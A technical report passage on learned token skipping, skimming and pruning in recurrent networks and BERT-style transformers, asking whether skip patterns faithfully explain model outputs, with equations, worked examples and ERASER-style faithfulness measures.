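# Learned token skipping in sequence models, and whether skip patterns explain their outputs

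## What token skipping is and what a faithful explanation requires

Token skipping reduces the computation a neural network needs to process a sequence. The network takes its input as a row of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or patches of an image, and an ordinary network uses the same amount of computation on each. Learned token skipping adds a gate, which determines whether a token gets the full computation, a reduced one or none. The gate learns which tokens to skip from examples, along with the rest of the network. Yu, Lee and Le (2017), in *Learning to Skim Text*, reported a text classifier up to six times faster than the same kind of network without skipping, at equal or better accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probe and Skip*, used computed scores instead of a learned gate and made a large language model up to 2.46 times faster at processing a long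 prompt.

A skipping network also leaves a record behind: for every input, which tokens it processed and which it skipped, layer by layer where it has layers. This record, the skip pattern, looks a good deal like an explanation. Imagine a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and give it this one:

> We saw it on Friday: slow at first, but superbly acted, funny and moving.

The network processes "superbly", "acted" and "funny", skips the other eleven words and outputs "positive". The question is what an observer can infer from the skips, and whether they support the natural conclusion that the network called the review positive because of those three words and that "Friday", "slow" and the rest played no part.

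Researchers in the field have been fairly optimistic. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial on networks that switch parts of themselves on and off, says that plotting these decisions will "almost always provide valuable insights into the predictions". It adds, however, that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analysing the plots. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) says that these techniques have an intrinsic ability to identify critical information. Whether this optimism is justified depends on where in the network the skip happens and what we require of an explanation.

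### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network goes through a text from left to right and keeps a single hidden state, a vector of numbers that holds what it has computed so far. Campos, Jou and colleagues (2017), in *Skip RNN*, write the basic step as

$$s_t = S(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before it and $S$ is a function that the network learns. After "Friday" the state holds some trace of the first five words. After "moving" it holds some trace of all fourteen, and a small classifier turns it into a probability that the review is positive. A word can reach the output only by way of this state. The steps also have to happen one after another, which is why long texts are slow and why skipping looked attractive here in the first place.

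The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, keeps a separate hidden state for every token and passes the whole set through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. In the attention step, the network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that $i$ may draw on, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

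$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Token $i$ then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The feed-forward step transforms each token's hidden state separately. Both steps add their result $F(X)$ to the incoming hidden states $X$, giving $Y = X + F(X)$. A token that skips a step therefore keeps its old hidden state.

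Attention mixes information from different tokens. After one layer, the hidden state at "funny" may contain information from "superbly" and "Friday". After several layers, it summarizes much of the review, so a transformer described as having "kept the word 'funny'" has kept this summary.

### Jumping, skipping, skimming and pruning

A jumping network moves ahead in the input without processing the tokens in between. Yu and colleagues built one that reads a few tokens, uses its hidden state to choose how far to jump, and resumes reading at the new position.

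Skipping is the general name for the whole family, and covers any case where a token misses some or all of the further computation. In a recurrent network the usual form is a gate $u_t$ that takes the value 1 or 0:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} S(s_{t-1}, x_t) & \text{if } u_t = 1 \\ s_{t-1} & \text{if } u_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

When $u_t$ is 0, the old hidden state carries over unchanged. Designs differ on whether the gate's decision depends on the current token. The network in *Neural Speed Reading with Structural-Jump-LSTM* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reads a word and then decides whether to update the state. The network of Campos and colleagues bases the decision on the hidden state alone, so it can decide before the word arrives.

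Skimming is milder than skipping because a skimmed word still changes the hidden state. In an example from *Neural Speed Reading via Skim-RNN* (Seo, Min and colleagues, 2017), "intelligent and invigorating film", the network runs its full update on "intelligent". For "and", it switches to a much smaller network that overwrites only the first few numbers of the hidden state (5 or 10 out of 100 in some of their experiments). Seo and colleagues also found that skimming gave higher accuracy than skipping outright, which suggests that the words their gate rated unimportant still contribute something.

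Token pruning in transformers removes a token's hidden state between layers, so later layers process a shorter sequence. According to *Where Do Tokens Go?* (2025), a study of pruning in image models, this usually happens after one or more layers, once the tokens have gathered enough context for a sensible decision. A pruned token has therefore taken part in the computation up to that point. Wu and colleagues distinguish pruning from skipping inside a transformer, where a token bypasses one step, keeps its hidden state unchanged and stays available to later layers.

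Terms vary between papers. Montello and colleagues use "token skimming" for methods that drop or merge tokens in vision transformers, and the nearest term in Scardapane and colleagues is "token dropping". Both terms cover what this report calls token pruning.

### Why the gate is hard to train

In ordinary training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the gate computes a score of 0.62 for "slow" and rounds it to 1, meaning "process". A slightly different weight gives 0.63, which also rounds to 1, so the output and the loss stay the same and the gradient is zero. The decision changes only at 0.5, where it jumps between 0 and 1. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for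 Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes the same difference between soft attention, which gives some inputs more weight than others and lets gradients through, and hard attention, which accepts or rejects each input and blocks gradients.

Trying every skip pattern is no way out. The fourteen words of the review already allow $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ patterns, and each further word doubles the number. Researchers have mostly used one of three remedies:

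- Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called REINFORCE, samples skip patterns, rewards those that lead to good outputs and makes the decisions in them more likely, which gives a gradient estimate that is right on average but very noisy.
- Gumbel-softmax sampling adds random noise to the gate's scores and replaces the hard choice with a smooth mixture of the options, which approaches a hard choice as training lowers a setting called the temperature.
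- Straight-through estimation makes the hard choice when computing the output, and pretends when computing the gradient that the rounding never took place, at the price of some bias.

None of this encourages the gate to skip tokens, so many designs add a skip penalty to the training objective, a term that rewards the network for processing fewer tokens. In the version of Campos and colleagues it is $\lambda \sum_t u_t$, which adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss for every token processed. Whether a network skips a token therefore depends partly on the penalty its designer chose. On an artificial task of adding two marked numbers in a sequence of fifty, their LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) processed about 81% of the tokens without the penalty and about 54% with it, and solved the task both times. So many of the tokens that one version processed and the other skipped were useless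 to both.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They illustrate the difference with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because highlighted content words accompany correct answers, but the highlights don't reflect what the model computed.

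Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out using correct answers to evaluate an explanation, since it should work for the model's mistakes too. The skip pattern in the review calls for caution by this standard, because "superbly", "acted" and "funny" are exactly the words a person might underline. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) remarks that skimming intuitively matches how people read efficiently. That resemblance makes a skip pattern plausible without making it faithful.

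Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs checking like any other. They point to attention weights, which researchers had read as built-in explanations until several studies cast doubt on them. Their point also applies to the argument one might make that skip patterns are different from highlights because the skips are part of the computation, not added afterwards. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, takes this view of models in which one component selects a piece of the text, called a rationale, and another produces the answer from the rationale alone. It treats these models as inherently faithful and reports no faithfulness scores for them, on the stated assumption that the two components are independent.

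The case against treating skip patterns as faithful by construction is stronger than the case for it. The argument for it assumes a classifier that receives only the selected words. A pruned transformer doesn't meet this assumption, because the hidden states it keeps have already used information from the ones it drops. Even in a network that does meet it, the choice of tokens may itself carry information about the answer, a problem called encoding. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the tests should measure how faithful an explanation is, since explanations simplify the computation and nearly all of them would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

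ERASER supplies two such measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives, on the full input $x$, to the class $j$ that it predicts. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the input without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale lowers the model's confidence in its output. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale alone preserves the output, so lower is better. Suppose the rationale is the three processed words, "superbly acted funny", and the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.96 on the full review, 0.93 on those three words and 0.71 on the remaining eleven. The sufficiency score is then 0.03, which is very good, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.25, which is modest. The comprehensiveness score is probably modest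 because the gate runs again on the shortened review and may now give the full computation to "moving", which it skipped when "funny" was present.

DeYoung and colleagues applied averaged versions of these measures to real film reviews, removing between 1% and 50% of the tokens. For one classifier, they compared ranking words by attention weight with ranking them by LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance from the model's outputs on altered copies of the text. The attention ranking agreed better with the words human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.129 against 0.187). The sufficiency scores hardly differed. On this data, the attention ranking was therefore more plausible but, if anything, less faithful.

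These measures have weaknesses too. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, stress that text with words removed is unlike the text the model was trained on, so the model's output may change because the input is strange and not because the missing words mattered. Redundancy between words is another problem, as in the example of "funny" and "moving". Madsen and colleagues also insist that removing the supposedly important words must hurt performance more than the baseline of removing random ones.

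### Four things a skip might mean

"The model skipped this token" can stand for at least four different claims:

1. Low information: the token carries little information in general, because it is common or easy to guess.
2. Irrelevance: the token does not bear on the task.
3. Dispensability: this model would give the same answer without the token, provided the other tokens stay.
4. No influence: nothing about the token entered into the computation of this output.

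People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, but the review shows that each of these inferences can fail. "But" is one of the most common words in English and generally carries little information. It still matters to the task, because "slow, but superbly acted" is praise, while "superbly acted, but slow" is closer to a complaint. In both, readers give more weight to the half that follows "but".

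"Friday" has no bearing on whether the review is favourable, but the network's output may still depend on it. Suppose the network is a transformer that prunes "Friday" after the fourth layer, and that, because of a quirk in its training data, the traces "Friday" leaves in other hidden states affect which words the gate keeps. Deleting "Friday" from the review might then make the gate keep "slow" instead of "funny", which might turn the output negative.

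The reverse is true of "moving", which is dispensable but may still have influenced the output. Without it, the network still outputs "positive", because "superbly" and "funny" are enough. But if the network pruned "moving" after the fourth layer, "funny" could have drawn on it for four layers, and the probability of 0.96 may partly depend on that. A word can contribute to an output even when other words would have been enough to produce it. Words that are dispensable individually may also not be dispensable together. The network might still output "positive" if either "funny" or "moving" were removed, but not if both were. The sufficiency score removes all the skipped words together, so it is a stricter test than removing them one at a time, but it still tests only whether the words are dispensable, not whether they influenced the output.

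The inference also fails in the opposite direction. Suppose a network that can jump over tokens skips "slow" based only on the words before it. It computes nothing on "slow", so replacing the word with "dreadful" would not change the output. It is then true that the word had no influence, but this does not show whether the word is relevant to the correct verdict.

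## How recurrent models learn to jump, skip and skim

Two networks can produce the same skip pattern on the film review by different procedures. One computes a score for "slow" and then leaves the word out, while the other computes the skip before it reaches "slow". Researchers published recurrent networks of both kinds between 2017 and 2019. Transformers have since replaced them, but it is still easiest to see what a skip depends on in a recurrent network, because its hidden state holds everything it has computed and a few equations describe the whole gate. The four designs below differ in what information the gate has, what a skip does to the hidden state, and what training rewards.

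### LSTM-Jump

LSTM-Jump, the jumping network of Yu and colleagues, has three settings: $R$, the number of tokens it reads before each jump; $K$, the maximum jump length; and $N$, the maximum number of jumps. The network reads the first $R$ tokens, updating its hidden state at each one. A small layer then uses the hidden state to compute a probability for each jump length from 1 to $K$, and for 0, which means "stop". The network samples from these probabilities. A jump of 1 moves to the next token, so a jump of $\kappa$ skips $\kappa - 1$ tokens and leaves the hidden state unchanged. The network then reads another $R$ tokens and samples again. It stops when it samples a 0, has used up its jumps or reaches the end of the text, and the final hidden state goes to the classifier.

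With $R = 2$ and $K = 5$, the network reads "We saw" in the film review, draws a 4 and lands on "slow". It reads "slow at", draws a 3 and lands on "superbly". It reads "superbly acted", draws a 0 and stops, so it never gets to "funny and moving". The network read "at" only because it reads words in blocks of two. In the experiments on long film reviews, the blocks were twenty words long during training, so the network may have processed a word in one of those skip patterns only because of the words around it.

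Two objectives train the network. An ordinary classification loss trains the LSTM and the classifier on whatever tokens the jumps happened to deliver. The jump layer learns by REINFORCE, with a reward of $+1$ if the final answer is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong. Over $S$ sampled runs, the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log p(j_i^s \mid h_i^s)\,(r^s - b_i^s)$$

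where $j_i^s$ is the $i$-th jump in run $s$, $h_i^s$ is the hidden state just before it, $r^s$ is the reward for the run and $b_i^s$ is a baseline, a learned guess at the reward based on the hidden state. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy. If the guess was 0.8 and the answer turned out correct, the jump becomes slightly more likely (a push of 0.2), and if the answer was wrong it becomes much less likely (a push of $-1.8$). Every jump in a run shares in the same final reward, including jumps that made no difference to the answer.

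As Hansen and colleagues point out, the reward takes no account of how much the network reads. Reading is limited instead by $N$, the maximum number of jumps. Yu and colleagues say that they could have relaxed this limit but kept it so that the network would learn to read fewer tokens. For the long film reviews, they trained with $R = 20$, $K = 40$ and $N = 5$ on texts cut or padded to 400 words. Five jumps allow at most six blocks of 20 words, or 120 words in total, so at least 280 positions went unread whatever they contained. If the skips are treated as an explanation, then, a jump over a word means that the network could read only a few blocks and that reading elsewhere tended to give correct answers. It does not mean that the word was too unimportant to justify a penalty for reading it, because there was no such penalty. Hansen and colleagues also object that this kind of limit is rigid,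 because it is the same for every text in a collection even though texts differ in how much reading they need.

The same trained network can skip different parts of the same text. $R$ and $N$ can be changed after training, and Yu and colleagues changed them in their tests. They also kept drawing the jumps at random at test time instead of always taking the most probable one, so the network may jump differently on two runs over the same review. The units it jumps over don't have to be words, either. For news articles, the network jumped over characters and could land in the middle of a word. For questions about children's books, it read the question first and then jumped over whole sentences.

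### Skip RNN

Campos and colleagues had two complaints about LSTM-Jump. Its three settings allow only some of the possible skip patterns, and someone has to devise a suitable reward for each task. Their own network, Skip RNN, avoids both with the update-or-copy gate $u_t$ described earlier. Behind the gate is a number $\tilde{u}_t$ between 0 and 1, the update probability, which grows during a skip:

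$$u_t = \mathrm{round}(\tilde{u}_t)$$

$$\Delta\tilde{u}_t = \sigma(W_p s_t + b_p)$$

$$\tilde{u}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \Delta\tilde{u}_t & \text{if } u_t = 1 \\ \min(\tilde{u}_t + \Delta\tilde{u}_t,\ 1) & \text{if } u_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $W_p$ and $b_p$ are learned weights. After each update, the network computes an increment $\Delta\tilde{u}_t$ from its new hidden state. If the increment is 0.5 or more, the network processes the next token. If it is 0.2, the update probability runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, so the network skips two tokens and processes the third. The hidden state stays the same during a skip and so does the increment, which means that the network can work out the length of the skip as soon as it finishes an update:

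$$N_{\text{skip}} = \min\{n : n \cdot \Delta\tilde{u}_t \ge 0.5\} - 1$$

Skip RNN's gate determines whether to skip a token before the network reads it. The value $\tilde{u}_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$ and on the earlier value $\tilde{u}_t$, both of which exist before token $t+1$ comes in. The input affects the decision only through earlier tokens, which shaped the hidden state. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* correctly lists the decision as depending on the hidden state and the state of the gate. Other later descriptions differ. Hansen and colleagues write that the network may ignore an update "based on the input", and Hansen (2021), in *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, says that jumping and skipping models in general decide from the current and previous inputs. Despite its name, Skip RNN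 jumps, because it sets a distance and performs no computation until it has covered it.

Because the probability accumulates, long skips need much finer control of the increment than short ones. To skip exactly two tokens, the network can use any increment between about 0.167 and 0.25, but to skip exactly twenty, it needs one between about 0.0238 and 0.025. Campos and colleagues found that their networks had some difficulty skipping many tokens at once, which they attributed to the accumulation. Some tokens may therefore get full processing only because the network could not skip far enough to pass them.

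The gate learns by straight-through estimation. The bias $b_p$ starts at 1, which keeps the increment above 0.5, so the network processes every token at the start of training. The objective is the task loss plus the skip penalty $\lambda \sum_t u_t$, which, unlike the budget in LSTM-Jump, penalizes every token the network processes. On film reviews of 400 words, an LSTM version processed about 370 words with no penalty, 186 with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and 84 with $\lambda = 10^{-3}$. The last setting lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

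A per-token penalty favours skip patterns that use fewer tokens, but it doesn't distinguish between patterns that use the same number and work equally well, so the network may learn any of them. In another experiment, Campos and colleagues trained networks to classify sound-like waves by their frequency, and sampled the same waves either 100 or 200 times. Without a penalty, the LSTM version used on average 56 of the 100 samples and 148 of the 200. They suggest this is because many skip patterns solve the task and nothing in the objective favours one of them. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the averages fell to about 13 and 20.

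### Skim-RNN

In Skim-RNN, by Seo and colleagues, the gate receives the current token. It joins the token's vector $x_t$ to the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and computes two probabilities, one for reading the token fully and one for skimming it:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b)$$

The network has two recurrent cells, a large one $f$ that produces a new hidden state of $d$ numbers and a small one $f'$ that produces only $d'$ numbers. The update is

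$$h_t = \begin{cases} f(x_t, h_{t-1}) & \text{if it reads} \\ [\,f'(x_t, h_{t-1});\ h_{t-1}(d'+1 : d)\,] & \text{if it skims} \end{cases}$$

With $d = 100$ and $d' = 10$, skimming a token takes about a tenth of the computation of a full update. At that size, the gate has 400 weights, compared with about 80,000 in a standard LSTM cell. It has to be this small, or deciding whether to skim would take as much computation as skimming saves.

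The gate's score for reading a word rather than skimming it is the sum of one term that depends only on the word and another that depends only on the hidden state. The hidden state can raise or lower the threshold for whatever word comes next, but it cannot make the gate rank "but" above "funny" in one sentence and below it in another. In a network with one layer, the gate therefore amounts to a fixed ranking of words with a moving threshold. In a network with several layers, the upper gates receive the output of the layer below instead of the word itself, so their rankings can depend on context. Seo and colleagues mention that other formulas for the gate are possible, as long as they require little computation.

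This example shows the steps on the three-word text "funny and moving", using made-up numbers and a tiny network with $d = 4$ and $d' = 1$. The hidden state starts at zero. The network does a full update if the score is positive and skims if it is negative.

| Word | Score from the word | Score from the state | Total | Probability of full reading | Hidden state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
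| funny | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 | (0.5, 0.8, −0.3, 0.6) |
| and | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.20 | (0.4, 0.8, −0.3, 0.6) |
| moving | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.40 | (0.7, 0.8, −0.3, 0.6) |

The large cell processes "funny" and sets all four numbers. This raises the threshold for reading later words in full, so the network skims both "and" and "moving", though it would have read "moving" in full at the start of a text. Suppose the classifier multiplies the four numbers by 1, 2, −1 and 1 and adds the results. The sum is 3.2, which gives a probability of 0.96 for "positive". If the text had ended before "moving", the sum would have been 2.9 and the probability 0.95. "Moving" therefore raised the output slightly, even though the skip pattern marks it as skimmed.

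In training, the network does not choose between the cells. It runs both and mixes their results, with weights from the Gumbel-softmax formula:

$$r_i = \frac{\exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the gate's probability for option $i$, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. The temperature starts at 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.5, which Seo and colleagues' schedule reaches after about 7,000 steps. Without the noise, "and" in the example would get a mixture of 20% full update and 80% skim at the start, and 6% and 94% at the end. So the network never trains with quite the hard choices that make up its skip pattern. Even late in training, a skimmed word still changes all four numbers of the hidden state a little, whereas in use it changes only the first.

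The objective adds a penalty to the task loss $L$:

$$L' = L + \gamma\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t -\log p_t^{\text{skim}}$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, 0.01 or 0.02 in the classification experiments. In the example, "funny" contributes 1.62 to the sum, "and" 0.22 and "moving" 0.51. Their average is 0.78, so with $\gamma = 0.01$ the penalty is about 0.008, next to a classification loss of 0.04. Skip RNN charges the same price for every processed token, but here the charge rises with the gate's confidence. A word with a 99% probability of full reading contributes 4.6. The penalty also keeps pushing on words that the gate already skims, because raising the probability of skimming from 0.80 to 0.95 still lowers the loss.

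A user can still change the threshold after training. If full reading required a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.5, the network would skim "funny" as well. Seo and colleagues present this as an advantage, since one trained network can run at several speeds. However, the record of read and skimmed words therefore depends on a setting that played no part in training. The probabilities behind the record can at least be compared from word to word.

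The training schedule matters too. For question answering, Seo and colleagues used a network that reads the text forwards and backwards with two layers in each direction, so each word gets four separate skimming decisions. When they trained this network with skimming from the start, the share of skimmed words was often too high or too low, and differed widely between the two directions. They got better results by training an ordinary LSTM for 5,000 steps before adding skimming.

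### Structural-Jump-LSTM

Hansen and colleagues built a network that can skip single words and jump over stretches of text. It has a standard LSTM and two small "agents", the reinforcement learning term for components that choose actions. The skip agent receives the current word, the LSTM's previous output and the last action of each agent. If it chooses to skip, the LSTM's state and output stay the same, the jump agent does nothing, and the network moves to the next word. If it chooses to read, the LSTM processes the word. The jump agent, whose only input is the LSTM's new output, then picks one of four destinations: the next word; the next comma or semicolon; the next full stop, exclamation mark or question mark; or the end of the text.

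Unlike Skim-RNN's gate, the skip agent has a hidden layer of 25 units between its inputs and its decision, so it can treat the same word differently in different contexts. The jump agent decides from very little information, which doesn't include the distance to the next comma. Suppose the LSTM has just processed "slow" in the film review and the agent chooses to jump to the next comma. The jump passes over "at first". If the reviewer had written "slow at first and for most of the second hour, but superbly acted", the same decision on the same information would have passed over nine words that turn a small reservation into a serious one.

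The reward directly penalizes reading. Each word the network reads adds $1/|\text{doc}|$ to the penalty, where $|\text{doc}|$ is the number of words in the text. Each skipped word adds half that, and words inside a jump add nothing. Training multiplies the penalty by a weight, 0.1 for most of the datasets, and subtracts it from a final reward. The final reward is 1 if the answer is correct, and otherwise the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.

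On the review of fourteen words, the total penalty would be 0.1 for reading every word, 0.05 for skipping every word, and about 0.007 for reading one word and jumping to the end. With two possible answers, a wrong one lowers the reward by at least 0.5. The reward therefore favors correct answers much more strongly than saving words, but once the answer is safe, the agents can increase the reward only by reading less. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the network gives it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so further evidence for it adds nothing. The agents can leave later words unread however much they bear on the verdict, and skipping them shows at most that the network could do without them.

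Hansen and colleagues chose the half penalty for skipping to encourage jumping. The split of unprocessed words into skipped and jumped ones therefore reflects this choice as well as the text.

The agents learn by an actor-critic method, a relative of REINFORCE. An extra layer, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and an action becomes more likely if the actual reward from that point on exceeds the estimate. Penalties for words read earlier don't count against the action, so the feedback is more specific than in LSTM-Jump, which uses a single reward for the whole run. The LSTM first learns to classify texts that it reads in full, and the agents become active only after that. A further term in the objective favours more even action probabilities, so that the agents keep trying different actions. After training, the agents work best on sentiment and topic classification when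 they take the most probable action. For question answering, Hansen and colleagues got better results by sampling actions from the agents' probabilities, so the skip pattern can vary from run to run, as in LSTM-Jump.

### Deciding before and after seeing a token

LSTM-Jump and Skip RNN decide whether to skip a token before receiving it as input, while Skim-RNN decides how to process a token after receiving it. Structural-Jump-LSTM combines both approaches, since its skip agent receives a word before deciding whether to skip it, but its jump agent passes over words without receiving them.

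When a model decides to jump before reading the words it jumps over, replacing one of those words (as with "slow" and "dreadful" earlier) cannot change the output, provided the random draws stay the same. Structural-Jump-LSTM is an exception when the replacement is punctuation, because a new comma would give the jump another place to land. Deleting a jumped word can also change the output, because all later words move one place to the left and a jump of four then lands on a different word. A changed output after deletion therefore doesn't show that the content of the deleted words mattered.

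The guarantee is weaker when the gate receives the token before deciding whether to skip it. The skip agent may skip "slow" but read "dreadful" in the same position, so replacing one with the other may change the output. Although "slow" never entered the LSTM's state, the agent used it in deciding to skip. The output still stays the same for any replacement that the agent would also skip. This doesn't hold in Skim-RNN, because the small cell writes some information about each skimmed word into the hidden state.

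A skip is better evidence that a token is irrelevant to the task, however, when the gate decides after receiving the token, because the decision can then respond to the token itself. A gate that decides beforehand can only predict what the next few positions are likely to contain, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on how regular the input is. The adding task of Campos and colleagues is regular enough for this to work well. The two marked numbers lie in the first tenth and in the second half of the sequence, so a network can safely skip from the first mark to the middle and ignore everything after the second. The trained networks mostly did this and, in the version with a skip penalty, never missed a mark. Film reviews have no such layout, and Campos and colleagues describe them as a case where it is hard to predict which words will matter. The fact that Skip RNN skipped "Friday"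 in a review is therefore almost no evidence about whether the word was relevant.

Some designs give the gate more information than the current token. *Leap-LSTM* (Huang, Shen and Deng, 2019) adds a summary of the text that follows, so the network can skip a word because a later one makes it redundant. According to the survey *Dynamic Neural Networks* (2021), a variant of LSTM-Jump called LSTM-Shuttle can also jump backwards, so it may still fully process a word that it first skipped.

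### The four designs side by side

| Design | What the gate receives | Hidden state when a token misses the full update | What training rewards | How the gate learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-Jump | Hidden state after $R$ tokens | Unchanged | A correct answer; only the limit of $N$ jumps holds down reading | REINFORCE |
| Skip RNN | Hidden state after the last processed token, plus the accumulated probability | Unchanged | Low task loss, with a cost of $\lambda$ per processed token | Straight-through estimation |
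| Skim-RNN | Current token and previous hidden state | Small cell overwrites the first $d'$ numbers | Low task loss and high skim probabilities, weighted by $\gamma$ | Gumbel-softmax |
| Structural-Jump-LSTM | Skip agent: current word, last LSTM output, previous actions. Jump agent: LSTM output only | Unchanged | A correct answer, minus a cost per word read and half that per word skipped | Actor-critic |

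LSTM-Jump, Skip RNN and Structural-Jump-LSTM save time by skipping some LSTM updates, which have to run one after another. Skim-RNN performs an update for every token but uses less computation for some of them. Transformers displaced all four models largely because they don't need these sequential updates. A transformer layer processes all the tokens of a text at once on a graphics processor, the kind of hardware on which Seo and colleagues expected no speed gain from skimming.

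## How transformer classifiers learn to drop tokens between layers

Token pruning speeds up a transformer classifier by removing some tokens between layers, so that later layers have fewer to process. It removes tokens rather than skipping steps because a transformer classifier has no sequence of steps to skip. Researchers developed the basic designs between 2020 and 2022 on BERT and closely related models. BERT is a transformer whose base version has twelve layers. It first learns from a large amount of general text and is then trained further, or fine-tuned, on a task such as labelling film reviews.

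BERT places a special classification token before the text, and its output layer normally predicts the label from only this token's final hidden state. Words can therefore affect the label only if attention carries their information to the classification token, either directly or through other words. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel.

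The pruning designs differ in the score used to choose which tokens to drop, how training handles the discrete choice between keeping and dropping a token, and what happens to a dropped token's hidden state.

### Attention received as a score

Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, observed that the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike from layer to layer, because attention keeps mixing them. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they could produce the label from some other token's final state, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. They reasoned that this redundancy must build up gradually, so the network could do without some of the states earlier on. To choose which, PoWER-BERT adds up the attention that each token receives:

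$$\mathrm{Sig}(w) = \sum_h \sum_{w'} A_h[w', w]$$

where $A_h[w', w]$ is the weight that token $w'$ gives to token $w$ in head $h$. The weights that each token gives out sum to one, so one token's score can rise only if others fall. The score also counts attention from every token equally, including tokens that the network is about to drop.

PoWER-BERT keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens at each layer. On RTE, a set of text pairs in which the network judges whether one text follows from the other, the input has 256 positions and the learned schedule is 153, 125, 111, 105, 85, 80, 72, 48, 35, 27, 22 and 5. The twelve layers then process 868 hidden states instead of 3,072. To learn the schedule, Goyal and colleagues temporarily replace removal with multiplication. They rank the tokens at layer $j$ by score and multiply the state of the $k$-th by a learned number $r_j[k]$ between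 0 and 1. The objective is

$$L + \lambda \sum_j j \sum_k r_j[k]$$

where $L$ is the task loss. The factor $j$ makes a token more expensive to keep in later layers. The sum of the multipliers at a layer, rounded up, becomes the number of tokens to keep there.

PoWER-BERT therefore learns through the penalty how many tokens to keep, while the attention weights determine which ones. The number is the same for every text in a dataset, whatever its length. Shorter texts contain padding, filler tokens that bring them to a common length, and the network can drop these first. Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers*, point out that SST-2 sentences average 26 tokens but enter PoWER-BERT padded to 64, so removing the padding alone would make the network about 2.5 times faster. The 2.4-times speedup that Goyal and colleagues report on this dataset is therefore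 not evidence that the network dropped many words.

Kim and colleagues' Learned Token Pruning uses the same score but averages it over heads and tokens instead of summing it. It learns a threshold $\theta$ for each layer and drops tokens that score below it, so the number of dropped tokens can vary with the text. To test whether this variation matters, Kim and colleagues trained one network with learned thresholds and another with a fixed schedule on short examples of a question-answering task. On the longest quarter of the test examples, the network with learned thresholds reached 91.8% accuracy and the one with the fixed schedule reached 75.4%. The fixed schedule had removed too much from the long texts, so a token could be missing from its later layers simply because the text was long.

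### Soft masks and real removal

Thresholds run into the usual problem of hard gates, which is that the gradient is zero. Learned Token Pruning gets around it with a soft mask that multiplies each token's hidden state at the end of the layer:

$$\tilde{M}(x_i) = \sigma\left(\frac{s(x_i) - \theta}{T}\right)$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the token's score and $T$ is a temperature. With a threshold of 0.10 and a temperature of 0.01, a token that scores 0.12 keeps 88% of its state and one that scores 0.08 keeps 12%. A penalty on the sum of the masks pushes the thresholds up. Only tokens that score close to a threshold have much effect on it, because the mask is nearly flat elsewhere.

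Kim and colleagues describe shrinking a token's state to zero as nearly identical in behaviour to removing the token. But unlike a removed token, a token with a zero state still takes up part of the other tokens' attention, even though it contributes nothing. Its key is zero, so its dot product with any query is zero, and the softmax turns that zero into a positive weight.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *Transkimmer* that models trained with soft masks remove tokens only once they are in use, and they blame this mismatch between training and use for a significant loss of accuracy. This is too harsh on PoWER-BERT and Learned Token Pruning, which both have a final training phase in which the network removes tokens and its other weights adapt. However, PoWER-BERT's schedule and Learned Token Pruning's thresholds are fixed after the soft phase, so the extent of the pruning is learned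 while the network can still use scaled-down copies of the tokens it will lose.

### Rewarding the right answer

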